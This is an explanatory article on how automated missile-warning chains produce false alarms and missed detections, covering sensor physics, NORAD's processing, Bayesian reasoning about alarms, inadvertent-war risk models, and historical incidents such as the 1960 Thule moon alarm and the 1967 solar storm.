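# Errors in automated warning chains and how human receivers have caught them

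## How an automated warning chain works and where errors enter

An automated warning chain turns a physical signal, such as the heat of a rocket motor, into a warning that an attack or a disaster is under way. A sensor detects the signal, computers process and classify it, and a message link carries the result to a display, where people assess it. Missile warning networks, air defence units and public alert services all use such chains. The receiver is the person or crew who gets the warning and can pass it on, question it or stop it.

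A warning chain can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning of an event that is not happening, and a missed detection is a real event for which the chain gives no warning or whose warning a receiver dismisses. In missile warning, a false alarm could lead a government to retaliate for an attack that nobody made, while a missed detection could leave bombers on the ground and leaders with no time to decide. Marsh (1985) argued in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* that planners cannot make one of these errors less likely without making the other more likely, which is true as long as the evidence stays the same. Better evidence can reduce both, which is one reason to add a second kind of sensor.

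Much of what the public knows about such a chain comes from an inquiry into the US missile warning system. In June 1980, faulty equipment twice showed American commanders a Soviet attack that did not exist, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described the whole system, from satellite to command post. Much of the hardware has changed since then, but the layout has changed less. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examined a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which oversees missile warning, and found the same reliance on infrared satellites and on ground radars to confirm their reports.

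### From launch to detection

In 1980, an American infrared satellite could detect the burning motor of a Soviet missile within seconds of launch, according to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987). The satellites were in geostationary orbit, each above a fixed point on the equator. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian research group, says each satellite carried a telescope set slightly off its axis and spun once every ten seconds, so that the telescope swept across the face of the Earth. Computers on the ground took minutes to process the raw data, and the system compared the heat signature with those of earlier Soviet launches.

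A false detection can occur at this stage when the sensor picks up noise or a natural phenomenon and the system reports a missile. Hart and Goldwater noted that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the Earth's surface give infrared signals similar to a missile's, and the 2011 instruction lists aurora, solar glare and interference among the background noise. Radars also make false detections. On 5 October 1960, a warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and the warning system indicated a massive Soviet attack. Engineers can reduce false detections by raising the threshold, the signal level above which a system reports a detection, but the system may then fail to report some real launches.

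Ground radars then track the body of the missile, and computers use the track to work out where it came from and where and when it will land. Hart and Goldwater expected Pave Paws, a radar system facing the sea approaches on the east and west coasts, to pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later. Another radar in North Dakota would track them in the last phase of flight.

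### From NORAD's computers to the message link

All these sensors reported to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command with an underground centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. A 1981 General Accounting Office (GAO) review for Congress, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in the system. The computers and their operators had to identify each object the sensors detected and decide whether it threatened North America.

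The system can also misidentify a real object at this stage. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, which led to a false report of a launch and an impact. NORAD was tracking more than 4,000 objects in orbit, and GAO found that its computers were too limited to follow most of them with the accurate method planners had intended.

The chain can also identify the type of object correctly but get its destination wrong. A missile's direction and trajectory allow a range of possible impact points, which GAO called a threat fan. If part of the fan lies over the United States, a training shot can resemble an attack.

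Mistaking test data for live data is a different sort of error, because no sensor has detected anything. NORAD used to test software on the same system that produced real warnings. On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data entered the live computers, and the displays showed a mass raid. After such a mistake, the warning will be false even if every machine further along the chain works correctly.

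Once the computers had a result, a communications segment put it into message form and sent it to the other command posts. GAO called this segment the most critical element of the system because it controlled all communications. NORAD also continuously sent a routine filler message over these circuits to show that each link was working. In 1980 the filler message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles.

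A message is corrupted when its content changes after the analysis is finished, either while a machine is assembling it or on the way to the receiver. In June 1980 a faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros in warning messages with 2s, although the computers that analysed the sensor data had made no error.

A message can also get lost, so the 2011 instruction provides for sending the same sensor data along two paths, a fast one for everyday use and a slower one more likely to survive an attack. Software at the receiving centre then deletes the duplicate, because receivers count missiles and a duplicate could inflate the count. If a unit reports one missile under two track numbers, which the instruction calls a "double release", the unit must cancel one of the reports immediately.

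### The four command posts and what each could see

The warning arrived at four command posts: NORAD's own, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) post at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that center's alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. SAC ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

The posts did not all have the same evidence. A direct feed is data that a command post receives straight from a sensor. A processed feed is data that it receives after another centre has analysed and reformatted it. On Hart and Goldwater's account, the feeds in 1980 ran as follows:

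| Sensor | What it detects | Feed to NORAD | Feed to SAC, the Pentagon and the alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Heat of a missile's motor | Direct | Direct, plus NORAD's analysis |
| Pave Paws radars | Mainly submarine-launched missiles in flight | Direct | Direct, plus NORAD's analysis |
| BMEWS radars | Mainly intercontinental missiles in flight | Direct | NORAD's analysis only |
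| Other warning radars | Missiles in flight | Direct | NORAD's analysis only |

For a submarine launch, a duty officer at SAC could compare two separately computed displays, but radar evidence of an intercontinental missile reached SAC only through NORAD. According to the Senate report, the satellites fed all four posts and could detect both kinds of launch. This does not quite support the assumption in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction on the Russian Forces website, that SAC had no direct signal for intercontinental missiles.

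NORAD's staff could not tell what their own equipment was sending to the other three posts until NORAD added a new display after the June 1980 alarms.

The last error that can occur before a decision is a misread display, where the screen is correct, or at least harmless, but someone reports something it does not show. Clear examples are scarce. According to a NORAD account, the Atlantic commander "incorrectly reported" signs of submarine-launched missiles during the alarm of 3 June 1980. The 2023 reconstruction could not match that report to any sensor or command post, so a misreading is possible but unproven.

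Duty officers at the four posts then conferred by telephone, in the first of three levels of conference, and NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. Without waiting for that judgement, SAC's duty officer could send bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, which they could shut down again if the warning proved false. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the judgement on whether an attack was under way separate from the response to it, although they admitted that the question had received little or no formal study.

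### Time limits and the second sensor

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. A submarine-launched missile can take less, because the submarine may be close to the coast; Hart and Goldwater's unclassified report gave no figure. They were also concerned that an early strike from submarines could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts, so the full chain might be available for only a short part of the attack.

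The system used dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two types of sensor that rely on different physics. A satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket motor, and a radar detects echoes from solid objects. Something that misleads one usually doesn't affect the other. Sunlight on clouds can mislead a satellite but produces no missile-like radar track, and the moon can mislead a radar but has no rocket plume. Borning judged that both sensor types were very unlikely to give false alerts at the same time under normal circumstances.

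However, waiting for radar confirmation may use up half of the available warning time. By Borning's figures, the BMEWS radars could detect an intercontinental missile within 15 minutes of launch, about halfway through its flight.

It also requires both sensor types to cover the same area. The 2011 instruction rates a sensor system green if it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat could come, so a green system can leave up to a quarter of that area uncovered. If commanders insist on both signals before they believe a warning, the failure of either sensor can cause them to miss a real attack.

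Commanders facing shorter-range missiles make this trade-off differently. Flight times in a regional war are so short that these commanders accept more false reports in order to get reports faster. The instruction calls this policy "assured" warning.

Two sensors of the same type offer less protection than two of different types. The instruction also calls for "stereo" coverage in regional warning, in which two satellites register the same missile from different angles to help locate and characterise it. But both satellites measure infrared, so a hot enough source on the ground could register on both.

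A common-cause failure is one fault that misleads several channels people thought were independent. Even two different sensors can mislead together if their data later pass through the same equipment. Similarly, agreement between command posts is good evidence only if the posts are using separate feeds. The standard illustration is the alarm of 9 November 1979. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the alarm did not look like a local glitch, because an attack was showing on screens at more than one command centre. All of those screens were repeating data from a single source.

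Engineers in other fields have the same problem. A 1996 draft guide by Canada's nuclear regulator, quoted in a National Academies volume, warned that backup systems lose some of their independence when they all use software to do similar jobs. It suggested remedies including independent and diverse sensors, and differences in function and timing. Hayes notes that in modern missile warning, the same satellites and ground stations supply both the strategic and regional systems, so a data fault or cyberattack there could affect both at once.

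### What a receiver can know that the machine does not

Borning observed that a computer system typically gives no sign that it has reached the limits of its design. The people who specified the 1960 warning system had not thought about the moon, so the system had no instruction for handling it. A person looking at the same output may know relevant facts from outside the chain, for example that technicians are running a test, that a space launch is scheduled, or that relations with the other country are calm. The receiver can also telephone another post and ask what its screens show.

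Receivers also have some idea of what a real attack would look like. Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that the command posts had concluded within minutes that the June 1980 data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence that a launch would produce, and different posts were receiving different indications. Most of this information was already in the system, but people had to put it together because the equipment was not set up to reject a warning on those grounds.

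This advantage is limited because almost everything a receiver knows about a distant launch has already passed through a computer. The 2023 reconstruction stresses that officers in June 1980 had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet still gave a good deal of weight to the display with the random numbers. It adds that calling NORAD may not resolve the matter if nobody there knows how the software generated the display.

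## How far a single alarm should be believed

The probability that a warning is true depends on how often the system detects real attacks, how often it raises an alarm when there is no attack, and how likely an attack was before the alarm. Engineers influence the first two when they set the alarm threshold.

### The threshold trade-off

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics with roots in radar research, uses two standard measures, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of real events for which the system raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of occasions with no event on which it raises an alarm. This is different from the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher.

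Suppose a sensor's readings average 0 when there is no launch and 3 during a launch, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the alarm threshold at 2, the sensor would detect 84 percent of launches and give false alarms on 2.3 percent of background readings. Lowering the threshold to 1 would raise those figures to 98 percent and 16 percent.

The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an alarm is when there is an attack than when there isn't. Lowering the threshold in the example reduces this ratio from about 37 to about 6. The more sensitive system catches more launches, but each of its alarms is weaker evidence. A better sensor eases the trade-off. If launch readings averaged 4, a threshold of 2 would catch 98 percent of launches, and the false-alarm rate would stay at 2.3 percent.

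Hart and Goldwater wrote that the missile warning system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections, and called this balance "a continuing problem". The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes examined describes the relationship between detection and erroneous reports as adjustable, but adds that the potential for erroneous reports "can never be eliminated".

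People downstream of the sensor also apply a threshold. In peacetime, the same instruction requires operators in regional warning units to release a missile report with two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may let them release it with one.

### How often the system raised an alarm in 1979 and 1980

The best public figures on American alarms come from the 1980 Senate report, which counted the telephone conferences at each of three levels. The first level, the missile display conference, was for duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have included the president.

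| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, or with changes to the sensors that might produce unusual data. They rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in 1980, and Hart and Goldwater did not explain why. No missile attack conference had ever taken place. Of the four threat assessment conferences, two followed the detection of real objects (a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch), one a mix-up with test data, and one the failure of a computer chip.

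These counts leave out some errors. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980. The total is also slightly disputed. GAO's 1981 review mentioned another threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* considers that mention a mistake.

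### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood ratio with the base rate, which here is the chance of an attack before anyone considers the alarm. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds of an attack before the alarm by the likelihood ratio to give the odds after it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system would detect 99 percent of attacks, and that it raises two serious false alarms a year, matching the number of threat assessment conferences in 1979. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, we would expect one attack and about 548 false alarms. The chance that any one serious alarm is true is therefore about 0.18 percent, or roughly 1 in 550, even though the likelihood ratio is about 180, which would count as strong evidence in most fields.

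If a second, independent sensor confirms 95 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 0.1 percent of false alarms, its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 950. It would confirm, on average, about half of one of the 548 false alarms, so a confirmed warning has about a 63 percent chance of being true. That is a large increase, but it still leaves more than one chance in three that nobody has attacked.

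The same alarm is more believable in a crisis because the base rate of attacks is higher. The table repeats the calculation with an attack chance of 1 in 1,000 a day.

| Chance of attack that day | After one alarm | If the second sensor confirms | If the second sensor stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 0.18% | 63% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 15% | 99% | 0.9% |

NORAD's procedures seem to have given tension more weight than the example does. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence report of an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so one sensor's alarm would be enough. In the example,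 moving from calm to crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 100, while confirmation by a second sensor multiplies them by 950. One alarm during a crisis gives a 15 percent probability of attack, which is hard to describe as high confidence.

The last column also needs some care, because silence is evidence against an attack only if the second sensor is working, covers the right area and has had time to detect the missiles. A broken sensor's silence is not evidence either way. But according to Blair, NORAD worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained outage, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated one as a positive sign of attack. A blank screen could therefore lower the estimate if officers thought the sensor was working, or raise it if they thought the sensor was out.

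A receiver may still need to respond to an alarm that is probably false. Someone who dismissed every serious alarm in calm times would be right more than 99 percent of the time, but would also dismiss the one real attack. Under the theory, the receiver compares the harm each mistake would do. At odds of about 1 to 550, a response makes sense if failing to respond to a real attack would be at least 550 times as harmful as responding to a false alarm. In the crisis example, the figure falls to about 5.5.

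A single alarm probably justifies starting bombers' engines even in calm times, since this does little harm if the alarm is false and could save the aircraft if it is real. Hart and Goldwater considered the engine starts of June 1980 prudent. A single alarm does not come close to justifying a missile launch, because a mistaken launch would be a catastrophe on the same scale as the attack.

### When the second sensor is not independent

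The jump from 0.18 percent to 63 percent depends on the two sensors being independent. If a common-cause failure affects both, the second is as likely to confirm a false alarm as a real attack. The likelihood ratio of its confirmation then falls to about 1, so the warning is no more believable than before.

Even a small overlap between the two channels' errors makes a confirmed warning much less reliable. Suppose a common-cause failure lies behind 1 in 100 false alarms, and the second channel always confirms those. In calm times, the probability that a confirmed warning is true would then be about 14 percent instead of 63. If the failure lay behind 1 in 10 false alarms, the probability would be under 2 percent in calm times, and in the crisis example it would drop from 99 percent to 63.

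In practice the overlap may have been much larger than that. Two of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 began with errors inside NORAD's own equipment, on which the other command posts partly relied. Engineers can measure how often one sensor reports noise much more easily than how often two will fail together, because joint failures are rare and often have causes nobody anticipated. After the base rate, the second sensor's 0.1 percent is therefore the least certain number in the calculation.

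### Models of war by false alarm

Some researchers have estimated how often a false alarm might lead to inadvertent nuclear war, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from alarm to launch. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, a policy of firing before the incoming missiles land. They argued that both superpowers expected to adopt this policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data on false alarms, they concluded that there was about a 50 percent chance of an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

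This figure assumes that the crisis has already begun and that launch on warning is in force. It covers only whether the alarm occurs, not what leaders would do about it, so it is not the chance of war. Barrett and colleagues point out that the earlier model included no estimate of how often such crises happen.

The researchers tried to fill that gap for the United States and Russia with a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must coincide for a failure to happen. In their model, an inadvertent war happens only if a false alarm occurs, it reaches the level at which leaders have to decide, and they choose to launch. The researchers treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. They took most of their data from 1977 to 1983, when the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year on apparent threats and either zero or two threat assessment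 conferences a year. They put the chance of a US-Russian crisis at between 0 and 6 percent a year, most likely 2 percent.

In this model, an alarm is most dangerous if officers have not resolved it by the time leaders must decide. If alarms take *y* minutes to resolve on average and leaders have *w* minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). The appendix by Barrett and colleagues gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely average for resolving an alarm. For American leaders under launch on warning, it gives a most likely decision time of about 20 minutes for an apparent attack by intercontinental missiles and about 3 minutes for one from submarines. With those values, officers would fail to resolve in time about 0.3 percent of alarms for intercontinental missiles and about 40 percent of alarms for submarine attacks. Russian leaders facing an apparent submarine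 attack would have effectively no time to decide.

The researchers then ran the calculation 10,000 times with different inputs, once on the assumption that leaders might launch in calm times as well as in a crisis, and once on the assumption that they would launch only in a crisis. Their preprint gives these yearly probabilities of inadvertent war:

| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
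| Launch possible in calm times and crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Launch possible only in crises | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The first range spans a factor of 350 and the second a factor of 5,000. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to any single value. One of the more useful trends is that the median in the first row would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have longer to find out that an alarm was false.

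The model's weakest input is the probability that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm that reached them. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which leaders had explicitly considered this, when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, and no launch followed. For calm times, they used a formula that gives an average launch probability of one in three after one case without a launch. For a crisis they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which averages one in two. These values reflect how little anyone knows, and they probably raise the estimated risk. But the researchers also warned that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail, which would make the true risk higher than estimated.

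The same method also offsets part of the benefit of having fewer false alarms. No American threat assessment conference has ever led to a missile attack conference, and the more of them there have been, the stronger the evidence that the next one won't either. When the researchers assumed fewer false alarms, the model therefore gave each one a higher probability of reaching the leaders.

### The base rate that nobody can measure

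A more basic objection to both the models and the Bayes example is that the base rate of nuclear attack is unknown, and a long record of no attacks is not enough to determine it. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war between the two countries rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly probability above about 8 percent. The same arithmetic applies to any event that has not happened in 37 years, including a deliberate attack.

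A yearly attack probability of 8 percent is about 1 in 4,500 a day. At that rate, a single alarm would still be true only about 4 percent of the time, so a lone alarm in calm times is probably false at any base rate that fits the record. The probability that a confirmed alarm is true varies much more with the base rate. It would be about 97 percent at the highest rate that fits the record and about 15 percent if the daily chance of attack were 1 in a million, so the 63 percent in the example could be far too high or far too low.

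Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, defends estimating the probability of catastrophes that have not yet happened. Analysts can study the sequences of events that would lead to one, as they do for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, and may find dangers they would otherwise overlook. He accepts that applying the method to nuclear deterrence poses significant challenges. His rough estimate, which Barrett and colleagues cite, is a failure rate of about 1 percent a year from all causes. This is close to their median of 0.9 percent, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because their figure covers only false alarms and they took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman's work.

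NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so the 2013 model had to use rates from three decades earlier, on the assumption that they still applied. Newer data would help with one part of the problem.

Nobody can measure the base rate, so the people who write the procedures have to assume one. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that if planners believe the other side could attack at any minute, that belief will shape both the checklists and the judgement of the officers who use them. On 6 June 1980, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft for the second time in four days, although its officers already knew the system was producing false messages.

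## Natural phenomena that sensors report as threats

Even without knowing how likely an attack is, a receiver can ask what set off the sensor. Sensors measure heat or radio energy, but they cannot directly measure whether it came from a weapon. Energy from the sun, the moon, clouds or fires can be enough to trigger an alarm. Two well-documented cases involve the BMEWS radars, which picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and radio noise from the sun in 1967.

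### Missile signatures and infrared backgrounds

The United States put its first operational infrared warning satellite into orbit in 1971. In *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) estimated that such satellites could extend the warning of missiles crossing the Arctic from 15 minutes to perhaps 27. They added that the programme had pushed hard at the limits of infrared discrimination, the ability to tell a missile's heat from other hot or bright sources.

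Rocket exhaust contains hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly at particular infrared wavelengths. The same gases in the lower atmosphere absorb much of the radiation rising from the ground at those wavelengths, so the Earth looks fairly dark to a satellite tuned to them. A missile stands out more against this background as it climbs above the thickest air.

The system identifies a missile by following a bright source over time, since one reading isn't enough. An early American satellite scanned once every ten seconds, so it would take about 18 readings of a motor that burned for three minutes. These readings form a signature, which includes how quickly the source brightened, how it moved and when it went dark. If the signature is close enough to that of an earlier launch, the system classifies the source as a missile.

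Most natural sources differ from a missile in at least one way. A large forest fire can be very bright, but it stays in one place and burns for hours. A meteor moves, but it usually fades within seconds. Aurora can brighten the background over a wide area of the far north, which the shortest missile routes cross.

Sunlight reflected from high clouds is harder to exclude. These clouds lie above most of the water vapour, so the atmosphere dims the reflection very little. The reflection can also brighten and fade over several minutes as the angle between sun, cloud and satellite changes. This is how sunlight caused the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983. Requiring a stricter match to known missiles might exclude such reflections, but it might also exclude a real missile that was of a new type or partly hidden by cloud.

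### The moon over Thule, 5 October 1960

The radar station at Thule had been in service for four days when the moon set off its alarm. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official history for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, describes four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, that sent out two fans of radar beams at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and from these readings a computer could predict its landing point to within about 300 miles.

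Thule did not yet have all the radars in the original design, which included a second type that would lock on to a suspicious object and follow it, partly to reduce false alarms. Budget limits had delayed these tracking radars, and construction of Thule's first one began only that month. The Air Force's 1957 requirement had called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's summary of it does not mention the moon.

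The radar detected real echoes of its pulses from the moon, which had risen in line with one of the radar's beams. According to *BMEWS*, an account of the Thule radars on a website about radar stations, the echoes swamped the processing equipment.

The long delay of the moon's echoes helps explain why the equipment could register the moon as a nearby object. A radar calculates distance by timing an echo. An echo from the edge of the Thule radars' range, about 2,500 nautical miles, takes 31 milliseconds to return, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the receiver times the echo from the latest pulse instead of the one that produced it, the calculated distance is far too short.

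An earlier radar can illustrate the effect without Thule's pulse rate. Stone and Banner, in a history of radar work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, described a radar for observing missile tests that sent 50 pulses a second. At that rate, an echo from an object 384,400 kilometres away would return after the radar had sent another 128 pulses, and the object would seem to be only about 670 kilometres away.

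At NORAD's operations centre in Colorado Springs, the system went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. Accounts differ on how many missiles it reported. Time's *Television Actuals*, describing a television re-creation of the night, gave more than a hundred objects, while *4-Minute Nightmare*, a newspaper article published more than a year after the event, gave one missile. Ray gave no number. The moon's surface curves away by about 1,700 kilometres between its nearest point and its edge, so a single pulse could return as echoes from different distances. This might explain the larger figure, but it is only an inference from the geometry.

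A real attack should have produced predicted impact points on the display, but the computer predicted none. According to Ray, this was why NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues gave the same reason and added that SAC, which received its BMEWS data through NORAD, also treated the alarm as false. According to Time, the computers showed no point of origin either.

Another clue took 20 minutes to appear. The system reported an object in the lower fan and then, as the moon climbed, one in the upper fan. Planners put the whole flight of an intercontinental missile at 33 to 46 minutes, so this was much too slow for a missile. However, the guaranteed minimum warning from the radars was only 15 minutes, so in a real attack anyone who waited for the second report might have waited too long.

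The best-known part of the story is an exchange between Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD, and Brigadier General Harris Hull, its chief of intelligence. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular history article, Slemon asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, and Hull answered that he was in New York, attending the United Nations. Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not launch a massive nuclear strike on their own leader, and called off the alert.

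Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues mentioned this conversation, so it is less certain than the missing impact points. But Khrushchev was in New York that week, and Slemon's reasoning would have been good. Khrushchev's presence there made a deliberate attack less likely, and a radar fault could not have affected that information. It would have been weaker evidence against an accidental launch or one that Khrushchev had not ordered.

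Many retellings add that the system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats this figure, but neither of the two official studies gives a probability for the alarm. Ray's history gives a figure of 99 percent, but this is the planned chance that a site with both kinds of radar would detect a missile raid. Without a document from the time that gives the 99.9 percent figure, "level five" is the safer description of what the system reported.

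It's also unclear how much alarm the report caused. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* described a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways and an engineer named Holmes woken at home by a telephone call. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012), which relied on the study by Wainstein and colleagues, said people quickly understood that the report was false. The two official studies support the calmer version, although official historians have some reason to prefer it.

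Engineers later changed the system so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer. Wainstein and colleagues called the change improved gating, where gating means filtering out unwanted radar signals.

Electrical interference from within the station caused the next false alarms. It came from vehicles near the antennas and from signal generators that technicians used while maintaining the receivers. Ray noted that these false alarms involved only one of the two fans, and that NORAD's staff did not overreact to them. The Air Force fitted suppressors to the vehicles and restricted the generators to screened rooms.

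### The solar storm of 23 May 1967

The sun gives off radio waves, so it can disturb a radar without returning an echo. On 23 May 1967 it gave off an extraordinary amount. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs that day from published measurements and the memories of people involved, some of whom co-wrote the paper.

Three large flares erupted from one group of sunspots within a few hours. At 606 MHz, a radio observatory at Sagamore Hill, Massachusetts, measured a burst of 373,000 solar flux units, the standard unit for the sun's radio output. At 184 MHz, the signal exceeded another instrument's range. A burst of about 1,000 units can begin to cause problems for a mobile phone mast whose antenna points at a rising or setting sun.

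The BMEWS radars operated at 440 MHz, between those two frequencies. Nobody was measuring the sun at 440 MHz, but Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the burst was extremely strong there too. The sun was low in the sky and in view of all three sites, and Thule's radar was particularly well aligned with it. According to the American Geophysical Union's press release *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war*, the flares disrupted the radars at all three sites.

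People interpreted the noise that the radars measured as jamming, in which an enemy transmits radio signals to blind a radar. NORAD was already watching for jamming. Ray recorded that its display included indications of electronic countermeasures, and that by May 1962 the Air Force had installed noise monitors at the sites as part of its protection against jamming. Knipp and colleagues write that commanders viewed full-scale jamming of warning sensors as a potential act of war. They also mention a similar mistake in the Second World War, when apparent enemy jamming of radar turned out to be noise from the sun.

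A hostile explanation was easier to believe because American forces were fighting in Vietnam and a war in the Middle East was less than two weeks away. SAC got bombers ready to take off. EARTH Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war* cites Knipp's view that some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway, but no detailed account exists of what each base did.

Military weather forecasters doubted that this was jamming. The Air Force had opened a Solar Forecast Center in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and soon moved it into NORAD's complex in Cheyenne Mountain, close to the officers who needed its advice. By May 1967 it was issuing four forecasts a day. Colonel C. K. Anderson commanded the unit, and his staff that day included Major Donald Sherry and Captain Lee Snyder.

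The forecasters had information from outside the warning chain. Observers in New Mexico were watching the flares, and the observatory in Massachusetts was measuring the radio bursts as they arrived. The forecasters used these limited data to convince senior NORAD officers that the sun was the likely cause. The bombers did not take off. According to AGU, a bulletin from the center that day also forecast a worldwide geomagnetic storm within 36 to 48 hours. The first shock wave reached Earth about 40 hours after the main flare.

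The evidence for the solar storm is much better than the evidence for how close it came to causing a war. Scientists published the radio measurements in the years after the storm. Knipp and colleagues based their account of the military response on a 1995 presentation about the Air Weather Service that mentions a "near incident" but does not describe it, on participants' recollections, and on tributes posted online after Anderson died in 2015.

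The 1995 presentation also says that the weather service notified NORAD in real time, but that outside agencies did not know about the storm and "made uninformed decisions". At least for a while, one command post had the correct explanation, but some people acting on the warning elsewhere did not.

Knipp and colleagues argue that a full launch of the bombers would have been difficult or impossible to reverse. X-rays from the flares had made the upper atmosphere absorb the high-frequency radio signals that SAC used to communicate with its aircraft. They add that SAC trained its crews to complete their mission unless clearly recalled. This claim is hard to reconcile with positive control, a procedure that, according to Wainstein and colleagues, let bombers take off on an ambiguous warning without a commitment to strike. *4-Minute Nightmare*, discussing a later alarm, similarly claimed that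 leaders would have had at least two hours to check before sending a final "go" signal. If crews needed such a signal, a radio blackout would have made an attack less likely. But the Soviet Union could still have seen a mass take-off as a threat, and SAC would have struggled to control the aircraft.

After the storm, the Air Force expanded its solar forecasting. Within months it set up a formal section to study the upper atmosphere's effects on radio systems, and in late 1968 it introduced a plan to combine several monitoring programmes. In 1973 it moved the forecast center to Offutt, SAC's headquarters. The growing use of military satellites also encouraged this expansion. The Air Force's solar radio stations now measure at frequencies including 410 and 610 MHz, which lie on either side of the band the 1967 radars used.

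The sun still disturbed radars despite forecasting. On 15 July 2002, Air Force forecasters issued a warning after observing a large flare, and a NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds". Knipp and colleagues attribute this false detection of incoming targets to radio interference. Engineers could keep the moon's echoes out of the computer, but solar noise still reached the radar, so someone had to recognise it.

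### Signs of a false detection

The position of the sun or moon is the easiest sign to check, because astronomers can calculate it years ahead. Operators have reason to suspect the moon if an alarm begins when the moon enters a beam, and the sun if noise rises and falls as an antenna turns towards and away from it. Alignment alone is weak evidence, however. Thule's antennas covered 160 degrees of the horizon, so the sun or moon was often in front of them, and an attacker could choose such a moment.

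Trouble at several sites at once is more ambiguous. It suggests a cause larger than any one radar, but an enemy trying to blind the warning system would also jam every site. It helps to check whether the disturbance has spread to things an enemy would have little reason to attack. The 1967 disturbance affected radio circuits across the United States and the Panama Canal Zone, and solar observatories could see its source. Nobody could compare BMEWS sites in 1960 because only Thule was operating; the Alaskan site followed in 1961 and the English one in 1963.

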